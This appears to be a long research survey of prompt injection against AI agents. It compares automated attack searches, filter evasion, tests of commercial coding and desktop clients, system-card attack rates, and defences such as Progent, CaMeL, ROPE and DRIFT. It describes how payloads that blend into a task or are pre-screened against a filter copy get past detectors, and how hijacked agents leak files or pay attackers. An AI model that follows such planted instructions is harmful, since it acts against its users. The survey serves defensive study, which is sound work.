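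### When the user leaves the action open

Sometimes a payload needs no suspicious wording because the user has already told the agent to act on what it reads. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks in their AutoDojo tests by how much each request left to outside content. In terms of the picnic example, the three categories are:

- **Fully specified.** The user gives the action and all its details, such as "Move my picnic to Sunday at two."
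- **Details left open.** The user gives the action, but the agent has to look up some of the details, as in "Move my picnic to the time on the organiser's page."
- **Action left open.** The user asks the agent to do whatever the content says, as in "Do everything on the organiser's to-do list."

The table shows AutoDojo's success rates on GPT-4o-mini, in per cent, for the two benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used.

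| Filter | AgentDojo: action open | AgentDojo: details open | AgentDojo: fully specified | AgentDyn: action open | AgentDyn: details open | AgentDyn: fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 60.5 | 32.3 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 26.1 |
| PIGuard | 54.2 | 31.1 | 17.3 | 26.3 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| ProtectAI | 45.8 | 18.5 | 3.9 | 32.5 | 21.7 | 5.5 |
| DataFilter | 54.2 | 38.2 | 20.5 | 58.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |

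With the action left open on AgentDojo, the search succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against each of the three filters. If the user has asked the agent to carry out a to-do list, an attacker can add a line about buying umbrellas that the organiser might have written word for word. A filter that checks only the text must treat both lines the same way, so it either passes the attacker's line or blocks a genuine one. DataFilter also checks the user's request, but the user asked the agent to do everything on the list.

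The same problem can arise when the user's request leaves only the details open. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed most of a prewritten payload from the bill, and that attack failed. But PIGuard left AutoDojo's version unchanged because no sentence in it read as an explicit instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

#### How much the filters explain

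The agent was easier to attack on open requests even with no filter, so the table alone doesn't show that filters work worse on those requests. A better measure is the share of AutoDojo's success that remains once a filter is in place. With ProtectAI's detector on AgentDojo, 58% remained when the action was open, 31% when the details were open and 12% when the request was fully specified. The differences were much smaller with PIGuard and DataFilter, but for all three filters on both benchmarks, the share was largest when the action was open.

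The AgentDojo figures for open actions come from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. For 13 successes in 24 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%, and it should be wider because the cases share so few tasks. AutoDojo generally did worst in the travel setting, which includes most of the fully specified cases but none of the four open-action tasks. Some of the difference between categories may therefore be due to the setting. AgentDyn has 114 open-action cases from 12 tasks and gives a similar ordering overall, but in its everyday-life tasks the undefended agent was about equally vulnerable in all three categories.

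Other models were harder to attack. On AgentDojo, when the user's request left the action open, AutoDojo succeeded 29% to 38% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash with these filters, 8% to 17% against GPT-5.4-mini, and at most once in 24 cases against Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that resists injections can protect the user even when the request gives the filter little information.

#### A limit on fast filters

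There is also a theoretical argument that some attacks can get past any fast filter. The 2025 paper *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, models exist for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. The model has enough computing time to recover a prompt's meaning, and the filter doesn't. The proof doesn't show that any agent in use today has this weakness, and the practical failures described above don't depend on cryptography.

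### What filters still do for a defender

Filters do slow an attacker down. In single runs by Deep and colleagues, the search fully exposed the undefended chatbot in round 9 and reached a score of 0.9 against the input filter in round 39. That roughly fourfold increase in rounds might deter someone testing payloads by hand but matters little to an automated search.

The increase may be smaller for an attacker who has a copy of the filter. In the earlier example, the attacker could write 1,000 candidates, run them through the copy, and send the real agent only the ten or so that passed. The expected number of tries on the agent would be 10, the same as with no filter. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard are both publicly available, so attackers can do this if they know which one the agent uses.

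Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, but they didn't measure this. The closest evidence is how well filters do against static attacks, which are what someone copying a known payload would use. PIGuard is very effective against these. Search programs could weaken this benefit because people can run them without knowing how to write a payload. AutoDojo's attacker needs only a place to plant text, a way to count successes and access to a commercial language model.

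Limiting feedback and the number of tries should help too, but the evidence is mixed. Jain and colleagues' experiment with removing the attacker's history suggests that feedback can matter a great deal, although it involved no filter. With PIGuard in place, Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo did almost as well after two rounds as after six, probably because it started from payloads that already worked on some agents. Telling the attacker which user requests each payload had worked on, instead of only the total, raised its success rate on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%. A limit on tries also can't stop attackers from running searches on their own copy of an agent.

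A defender can also keep a record of earlier attempts. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the target started fresh each round and in 17 of 54 when it had access to the earlier rounds. Attackers whose instructions were adapted to this memory did even worse, with 8 successes. However, the target was a model with access to the whole exchange, while a filter usually checks each tool response separately. An attacker who plants text on many pages might also leave no history visible to a single user's agent.

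Finally, a defender can retrain a detector on the payloads that a search finds. Ma and colleagues consider this worthwhile but note that an attacker can run the search again on the new detector. They did not test how much harder the next search would be. Nasr and colleagues cite image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against new ones. Training gave real protection only when developers kept searching for new attacks as the model learned, and then only against the kinds of attack they had searched for.

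## Success rates against deployed clients and frontier models

Most of the success rates so far come from agents that researchers built for a benchmark. A deployed client has its own system prompt, often asks the user to approve tool calls, and may run a newer model. Researchers have tested several deployed clients, but mostly with handwritten payloads. The best evidence on how well frontier models resist automated searches comes from benchmarks and the developers' own reports.

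### TIP in LM Studio and VS Code

Shen and colleagues tried TIP's payloads in two clients: LM Studio, a desktop application for running open models, with Qwen2.5-7B, and the code editor VS Code, with GPT-4o. They ran a weather server that returned a real forecast with a payload in its summary field. The payload contained an instruction to give the attacker's link as the official source of the forecast. When the user asked for a two-day forecast for Banff National Park, both agents gave an accurate one and included the link.

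These trials show that the attack can work through a real client's software, but not how often. Shen and colleagues describe one query in each of the two clients, run on their own computer, and give no success rate. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial is compatible with any true rate above about 2.5%. The goal was also fairly easy. The agent only had to add a link to its answer, so it made no second tool call that a user could have refused.

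Shen and colleagues argue that even a low success rate would matter at scale. If a payload works 1% of the time and people call the tool a million times a day, the attacker succeeds 10,000 times a day. A failed attempt usually produces an ordinary answer, so users have little reason to complain. This arithmetic applies to an attacker who runs a popular server and can poison every response, while someone who plants text in one email gets far fewer chances.

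### Seven clients and four handwritten payloads

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven clients for their paper *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. A shorter paper by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, describes the same client versions, payloads and findings, so the two count as one study.

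The researchers connected each client to a malicious server on their own computer and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They wrote the payloads by hand and placed them in tool descriptions. The results are weak evidence about payloads in tool responses, because Sakib and colleagues found that some models resist payloads in one of these places much better than in the other.

One payload told the agent to read private configuration files and pass their contents to the tool. Another was meant to log every tool call along with the user's request. A third called for a link whose visible text hid its real address, and the last told the agent to download and run a script. The researchers rated a result "unsafe" if the attack succeeded without detection, "partial" if it went ahead with warnings or limits, and "safe" if the client prevented it.

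| Client | Model | Reading files | Logging | Hidden link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, on default settings | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
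| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Cursor accounted for four of the five unsafe results. Huang and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each test, so these ratings can't be turned into success rates.

#### Was it the client or the model?

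Huang and colleagues conclude that the client matters more than the model, because the same model gave different results in different clients. Some evidence supports this. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Sonnet 4.5, and only Claude Code had a partial result for reading files. But Cursor, which had by far the worst results, chose among several models by default, so a weaker model could explain at least some of its failures.

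The models also provided much of the protection. Continue had no injection detection of its own but was safe in three of the four tests, and Huang and colleagues attribute its file-reading result to a refusal by Sonnet 4.5. They say Cline detects injections by pattern matching, but the warning they cite as evidence, in which Cline raises "an important security concern", reads more like a reply from the model than the output of a filter.

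#### What the ratings measure

Some of the ratings don't measure resistance to injection. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", and in the same test the researchers directly urged Claude Desktop to download it. If they did the same with Cursor and Cline, those two results show only that the clients will run a script when the user asks. According to Huang and colleagues, Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the hidden link because a terminal can't display one.

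Claude Desktop's partial result for logging is also doubtful. The client never called the logging tool on its own, though it would have if the user had asked. This may be why the paper reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop despite the partial result.

The two papers differ most on Cline. The longer one recommends Cline and Claude Desktop for security-sensitive work. The shorter one also reviews earlier vulnerability reports, and based on these Huang and colleagues rate Cline as high risk, the worst rating they give any client outright. Cline can edit files, run commands and chain tools together, so injections could do a lot of damage even if few succeed.

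#### Protections in the clients

Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without checking them. Cline and Gemini CLI made partial checks, and none of the seven scanned descriptions systematically. Only Claude Desktop and Cline gave users clear warnings about risky actions, and only Cline kept a full log of tool calls. Huang and colleagues relied on documentation rather than tests to determine whether the clients isolate tools from the rest of the computer.

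Approval dialogs offered limited protection. Claude Desktop and Cline listed every argument of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. In the file-reading attack, the stolen text would have been in one of these long arguments, where a user who approves calls out of habit could easily miss it. Cursor also asked for approval, but did not warn that the call involved sensitive files.

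### MCPSecBench

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran each attack in *MCPSECBENCH* 15 times, so their results are success rates. They tested Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI agent with GPT-4.1, and a later version of Cursor on its default settings. The benchmark covers 17 types of attack, many of which are not prompt injection. For example, a man-in-the-middle attack intercepts traffic between client and server, and another attack exploits a known bug in the client's code, so even a model that resisted every injection would not stop either one.

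The table compares the success rates of four kinds of injection with that of the man-in-the-middle attack. "Tool poisoning" usually means placing instructions in a tool's description.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the user's own prompt | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
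| Man-in-the-middle | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 17 attacks succeeded every time on all three platforms, and five of those nine targeted the protocol, configuration or software. An average over all 17 would therefore be a poor measure of how well a client resists injected text.

The 0% success rate for indirect injection on OpenAI's platform is weak evidence of resistance, because Yang, Gao and colleagues also measured a 0% refusal rate for this attack. All 15 runs may have been what they call execution errors, which are attacks that fail for unrelated technical reasons. Or the agent may have ignored the payload, which the study doesn't record as a separate category.

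The same uncertainty affects the other two platforms. Claude Desktop's 33.3% success rate comes from 15 runs, with five successes, two refusals and eight runs that were neither. Cursor had four successes, no refusals and 11 runs that were neither. If the unexplained runs were all technical failures, the attack succeeded in five of seven valid runs on Claude Desktop and in all four on Cursor. Even if all 15 Claude Desktop runs were valid, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 15% to 58%.

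Tool poisoning worked every time on Claude Desktop, although the same client had refused or ignored most of the handwritten payloads in the seven-client study. The two studies used different payloads and different Claude models. Yang, Gao and colleagues suggest that attacks from the server did well because they misused tools without the wording that models usually refuse. Tool poisoning still succeeded in at least 13 of 15 runs on every platform with either of two published protections in place.

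Neither study used a search to improve its payloads. The low rates are therefore for static attacks, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

### Tree search against GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, and used another copy of GPT-5 to write the payloads. As the previous section described, no method succeeded in more than 4.7% of tests, but universal payloads worked at least once on 30% of the 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals.

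Dividing the overall success rate by the share of pairs that broke at all gives the success rate on those pairs. For universal payloads it was about 16% (4.7 / 30). Single-task payloads had nearly the same overall rate, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of pairs, so their rate on those pairs was about 32%. An attacker who can't choose the victim's task would probably benefit more from broad coverage, while one who knows the task and can test payloads on a copy of the agent would prefer the higher rate.

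The universal payloads never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search. Success on the small model Qwen3-4B fell only slightly in that setting. Payloads did work on GPT-5 for new combinations of tasks within the three settings used in the search, so the payloads seem to have been fitted to those settings.

The choice of attacker model mattered even more on GPT-5 than on Qwen3-4B. When GPT-5-mini wrote the payloads, the success rate was 2.8% for single-task payloads and 0.4% for universal ones. The 4.7% figure therefore applies to one attacker model and one search budget, and a stronger attacker might exceed it.

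TAP's evaluator was also less precise on GPT-5 than on Qwen3-4B. Only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had actually succeeded, so the search may often have stopped too early.

#### How GPT-5 resisted

GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, even when the payload told it not to ask questions. This usually defeated the attack, because a payload can't reply. In a real client, the question would also go to the user, who might notice that something was wrong.

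Payloads that openly ordered the agent to abandon its task often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. Those that succeeded on GPT-5 fit in with the user's task. In one test with a bill, GPT-5 flagged an account number that looked odd and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. Hofer and colleagues point out that a monitor looking for override wording could catch the open orders but would have trouble with payloads that fit the task. If newer models already ignore the payloads that a phrase list catches best, the list adds less protection than its detection rate suggests.

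### When payloads transfer

An attacker who can't test payloads on the target has to find them on another model. Hofer and colleagues took GCG payloads optimised on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and only payloads that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the success rate in the first row of the table is higher than GCG's overall rate.

| Model | Single-task payloads | Universal payloads |
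|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The payloads kept about a third to three-quarters of their success rate on other Qwen models, even one almost 60 times as large, but mostly failed on models from other developers. In contrast, TIP's payloads worked at least 96% of the time on three open models outside its scoring pool.

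Several differences could explain the gap. TIP scored each payload on models from three developers, whereas Hofer and colleagues searched on a single model and suggest that using several might improve transfer. GCG's payloads also consist largely of odd strings of tokens, which may exploit quirks of one model family, while TIP's are written in ordinary language. Finally, TIP's targets were older models with much less resistance to injection.

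Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on small open models do not transfer to frontier models, but they tested transfer only for GCG. They ran TAP directly on GPT-5 and did not measure how well TAP payloads found on Qwen3-4B work against it.

Hofer and colleagues note that in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 95 of the attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. People wrote these attacks, so the strangeness of GCG's text can't be the only barrier to transfer.

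Attacks that beat the competition's most resistant models often worked on others too. Success on a hard target is therefore much better evidence that a payload will work elsewhere than success on an easy target, which is a poor predictor of success on harder ones.

### Rates in system cards

The newest figures for frontier models come from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's are the most detailed on prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, reports injection results separately for each surface (the setting in which the agent works, such as a code editor or a web browser).

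For some of these tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic has also hired professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and at least one of its cards covers a live bug bounty. The safeguards in the table are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
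| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | up to 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
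| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5 from the company Digital Applied (2026). The Opus 5 figures and the Gray Swan result for Opus 4.8 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

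#### One attempt or two hundred

The success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. On Opus 4.5 it rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but far below it at 100, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern in computer use, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time but about a fifth of the attacks still hadn't worked after 200 attempts.

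The 0.41% rate for Fable 5 is probably also a rate per attempt with safeguards on, because Digital Applied compares it with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat gives as the rate for single attempts with safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker allowed 200 attempts at each scenario would break about 56% of scenarios. The real share is probably much lower because successes cluster in certain scenarios, but 0.41% would still understate what a persistent attacker could do.

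#### Comparing models

Success rates also vary with how the model is deployed. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. A company that relied on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

Comparisons across cards are less reliable. In coding tests without safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, while 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be weaker there, but it is at least as likely that the attacker had become stronger or the scenarios harder. Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because they come from the same test with the same number of attempts. The attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

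Opus 5, whose model card Anthropic published on 24 July 2026, had a 0% attack success rate in the browser. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's headline put the browser agent's rate at 31% before safeguards, in a test with 129 web environments kept out of training. The Opus 5 test also had 129 scenarios, so it may have used the same ones. However, The Decoder reports that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the safeguards were on. If so, the drop from 31% to 0% reflects both a better model and the safeguards. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the same attackers might be able to break as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

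Anthropic's other 2026 system cards also point to progress. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, though it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, notes better resistance to indirect injection.

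#### OpenAI and Google

Figures for OpenAI's and Google's models are harder to compare with these. The Decoder reports success rates of up to 92% against rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, presumably after 100 attempts. Both models are about a year old. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.1 don't provide a comparable figure, because OpenAI did not report how many attempts they took. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

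A low attack success rate in a system card is also weak evidence of robustness if the attacker was weak. In the Google DeepMind experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the same target models resisted attack in far fewer scenarios when a stronger model ran it.

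## Defences that do not have to recognise the payload

PIGuard judged the text of AutoDojo's poisoned bill and failed to stop it. Another kind of defence limits what the agent can do after reading a text, without judging the text itself. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they recommend giving agents less freedom.

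Their plan-then-execute pattern is a simple example. Suppose a user types, "Pay the electricity bill in december.txt." Before reading the file, the agent commits to a plan of two tool calls, one to open the file and one to make a payment. If somebody has added a line to the file asking the agent to change a password, the attack fails because the password tool isn't in the plan. But the account number for the payment has to come from the file. If the attacker has replaced it, the agent pays the attacker while still following the plan.

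### Progent: rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, control the agent with a policy, a list of rules about which tools it may call and with which arguments. For the bill, the process would run as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the first policy. It might allow the agent to open december.txt and to make a payment, with the account still open.
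2. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the call with the policy and blocks it unless a rule allows it. The password change fails here, however persuasive the payload was.
3. As the agent learns more, a language model can propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If not, the change takes effect automatically. If so, it needs approval.

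A payload that fools the model in step 3 therefore can't unlock the password tool by itself. The replaced account number is harder to stop. If the policy already allows payments to any account, limiting them to the account in the bill only narrows the policy, so the change takes effect without approval even if the attacker put that number there. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

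The protection also depends on who approves the wider policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead the update step to relax the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Shi and colleagues approved every request automatically in their main tests, to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and to 2.5% with the first policy alone. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so asking a person each time might be practical.

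### CaMeL and ROPE: where a value came from

CaMeL separates the model that plans from the model that reads. When a user asks for a payment based on details in a file, a privileged model sees only that request and writes a short program to open the file, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. A quarantined model with no tools does the extracting. CaMeL records where each value came from and, before the payment, checks those origins against a policy written for that setting. A policy that accepts payees only from the user's request or saved contacts would block an attacker's account number in the file, but it would also block the genuine one if it appeared only there.

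In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this lost utility by adapting the rules to each request. Before a task begins, the developers list the tool arguments that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each a default rule. When a request arrives, a language model called the router adjusts these rules after reading the request and some trusted account details, but no tool responses. Depending on the task, an argument's value may have to appear in the request itself, in content from an authenticated sender the user named, or in the user's own protected records.

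For an argument with a rule *m* of this kind, the set of acceptable values is

Adm(*m*) = {*v* : *v* occurs whole in some text from a source that *m* accepts}.

Ordinary code blocks the call if the value is outside the allowed set. Unlike a filter's verdict, D(*a*), the set's definition does not involve the planted text *a*. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text can't change ROPE's decision about a given value, although it can still change which calls the agent attempts.

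ROPE treats the whole body of an ordinary file as untrusted, even if the user named the file, because anyone might have written in it. If the file is an electricity bill from a company the user has paid before, and the rule accepts past payments, the genuine account number passes and an attacker's fails. If it is the user's first bill from the company, ROPE blocks both. In one of the study's tests with no attack present, the agent downloaded an electricity bill and tried to pay it, but ROPE blocked the payment because the payee appeared nowhere else.

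### DRIFT: a plan and a judge

*DRIFT* (2025) describes a more flexible defence that relies on language models at several points. A planner reads the user's request and writes the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist of argument values. If the agent departs from the sequence, another model, the validator, judges whether to allow it. A third component removes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

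With the electricity bill, the planner would expect the agent to open the file and make a payment, so a password change would go to the validator. The attacker then has to make the change look necessary for paying the bill, and can use a search to look for wording that does this.

### Results under AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's black-box search against all four defences. The table gives the adaptive attack success rate, then the utility with no attack present, both in per cent.

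| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 / 66.7 | 8.7 / 77.2 | 34.7 / 63.2 | 16.5 / 89.5 |
| Progent | 7.7 / 63.2 | 1.5 / 73.7 | 3.6 / 57.9 | 4.6 / 78.9 |
| DRIFT | 6.4 / 49.1 | 1.0 / 50.9 | 9.0 / 66.7 | 2.8 / 59.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 / 26.3 | 1.8 / 52.6 | 0.3 / 28.1 | 0.5 / 38.6 |
| ROPE | 4.4 / 59.6 | 1.8 / 66.7 | 3.9 / 59.6 | 1.5 / 73.7 |

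On GPT-4o-mini, all four defences did much better than PIGuard. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced utility more than any of the other nine defences tested. Progent and ROPE usually reduced utility less, though ROPE lowered it by about 16 points on DeepSeek. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so its results for ROPE are not independent.

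A defence may add little to a model that is already resistant, as with the fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo succeeded in 1.8% of cases with no defence and 1.5% with DRIFT, a difference of one case in 389. DRIFT also lowered the model's utility from 70.2% to 45.6%.

CaMeL's effect on utility may depend heavily on the model or the set-up. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentDojo and found that CaMeL lowered Qwen3-4B's utility only from 61.9% to 57.7%. Utility losses were much larger on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL there because it needs extensive policies for each setting, and earlier tests had found that it completed no tasks. Progent, which had reduced utility only slightly on AgentDojo, cut GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. DRIFT cut it to 18.3% and ROPE to 43.3%.

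#### Why a judge helps the search

AutoDojo more than doubled the static attack's success rate against DRIFT on all five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 2.6% (10 cases) to 6.4% (25 cases). In a separate test on AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B, Ma, Xiao and colleagues found that it rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

DRIFT's judgements depend partly on text the attacker wrote, so the defence contains something very like a filter. The search keeps the payloads that succeeded against both the agent and the judge, so the attacker doesn't need to know that a judge exists.

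CaMeL's quarantined model also reads the attacker's text and can be fooled into returning a false account number. But it can't decide whether the payment goes ahead, and the record of where the number came from stays the same. AutoDojo changed CaMeL's results by at most one case on any model. Progent falls in between, because a language model reads tool responses when it updates the policy, but ordinary code enforces that policy. Against Progent, AutoDojo succeeded slightly less often than the static attack on GPT-4o-mini (7.7% compared with 8.2%) and more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.6% compared with 1.5%).

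The attack success rates for Progent and DRIFT are probably too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B inside both defences during the search and GPT-4o in the final test, so the payloads were adapted to a different model from the one they were tested against. With an equal budget, one of the earlier adaptive attacks also did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini.

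### Wrong policies and false data

A defence that restricts actions can enforce the wrong restriction. In one attack-free trace that Ma, Xiao and colleagues examined, a user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had shared by email and send the summary back to her. DRIFT's planner guessed Lily's address before the agent had read her email. DRIFT then blocked a reply to her real address, and the summary went to the guessed one.

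ROPE depends on its router in a similar way. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 0.3% of AgentDyn cases. With the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which loosened 67 default rules where Opus loosened 2, they succeeded in 5.8%. Preventing routers from loosening any rule brought the rate to zero, but agents with the cheaper routers then completed only 15% to 18% of user tasks.

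ROPE's proof also assumes that the developers have listed every harmful argument, that the platform's labels are accurate, and that no tool is malicious. The last assumption excludes the attacker in the TIP study, who runs a tool server. ROPE might still stop such a server from supplying a new payee, but it would offer little protection if the attacker controlled the tool that returns the user's payment records.

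An attacker may not need a forbidden action. In the Lisbon example, a weather server could falsely report rain on Saturday, and the agent would move the picnic as the user had asked. Progent's rules would allow the call, and ROPE would not flag a date the user had chosen. TIP's attack on VS Code needed only a link in the agent's answer, so rules about tool calls would not apply to it.

Of the 51 static attacks that got past ROPE, 23 put the harm in the agent's reply to the user, for example by recommending a particular hotel. Another 21 put harmful content in something the agent was allowed to send, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to untrusted content.

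A defence that blocks a bad payment leaves the bill unpaid, which may be all the attacker wants. None of the 41 defence papers surveyed by Wang and colleagues offers protection against attacks meant to stop an agent from working.

### Training on the attacks a search finds

Developers can also train the model to ignore payloads, using attacks found by search programs such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. But in the study *PIPETTE*, training on more attacks reportedly left agents easier to hijack in three of four tests (Zorz, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, 20 November 2026).

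He and colleagues used two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect payloads on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.8% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and produced 4,282. They then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded correct actions, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

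They tested every copy on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three attacks it had not seen in training: a prewritten attack, TAP, and a genetic search. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. The last column is for payloads from a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's payloads | PISmith's payloads | PIPETTE's payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
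| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The evidence that PISmith's larger collection was worse is weak. The biggest gap is 19 hijacked pairs against 11, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two pairs each. As Zorz notes, the 40 pairs were also a deliberately hard test, since simple attacks had already worked on all of them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

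The study also compared collections from two different attackers, so it did not test the effect of enlarging one collection. A result cited in *AutoPI* comes closer to such a test: adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. But a large collection can't be harmful in itself, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three on both models and gave the best protection in all four tests.

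#### Many wordings of a few attacks

He and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of variety in the attacks. Once an attacker model finds a way to redirect the agent, it earns rewards by reusing it on other tasks. The measures that RL-Hammer and PISmith use to encourage variety act on the wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. A model trained on these attacks may learn to resist that idea but few others.

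To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful payload redirected the agent. They then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained an unfamiliar family of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE's attacker, which earns an extra reward when a successful payload uses a strategy not yet in the set, reached about 0.60.

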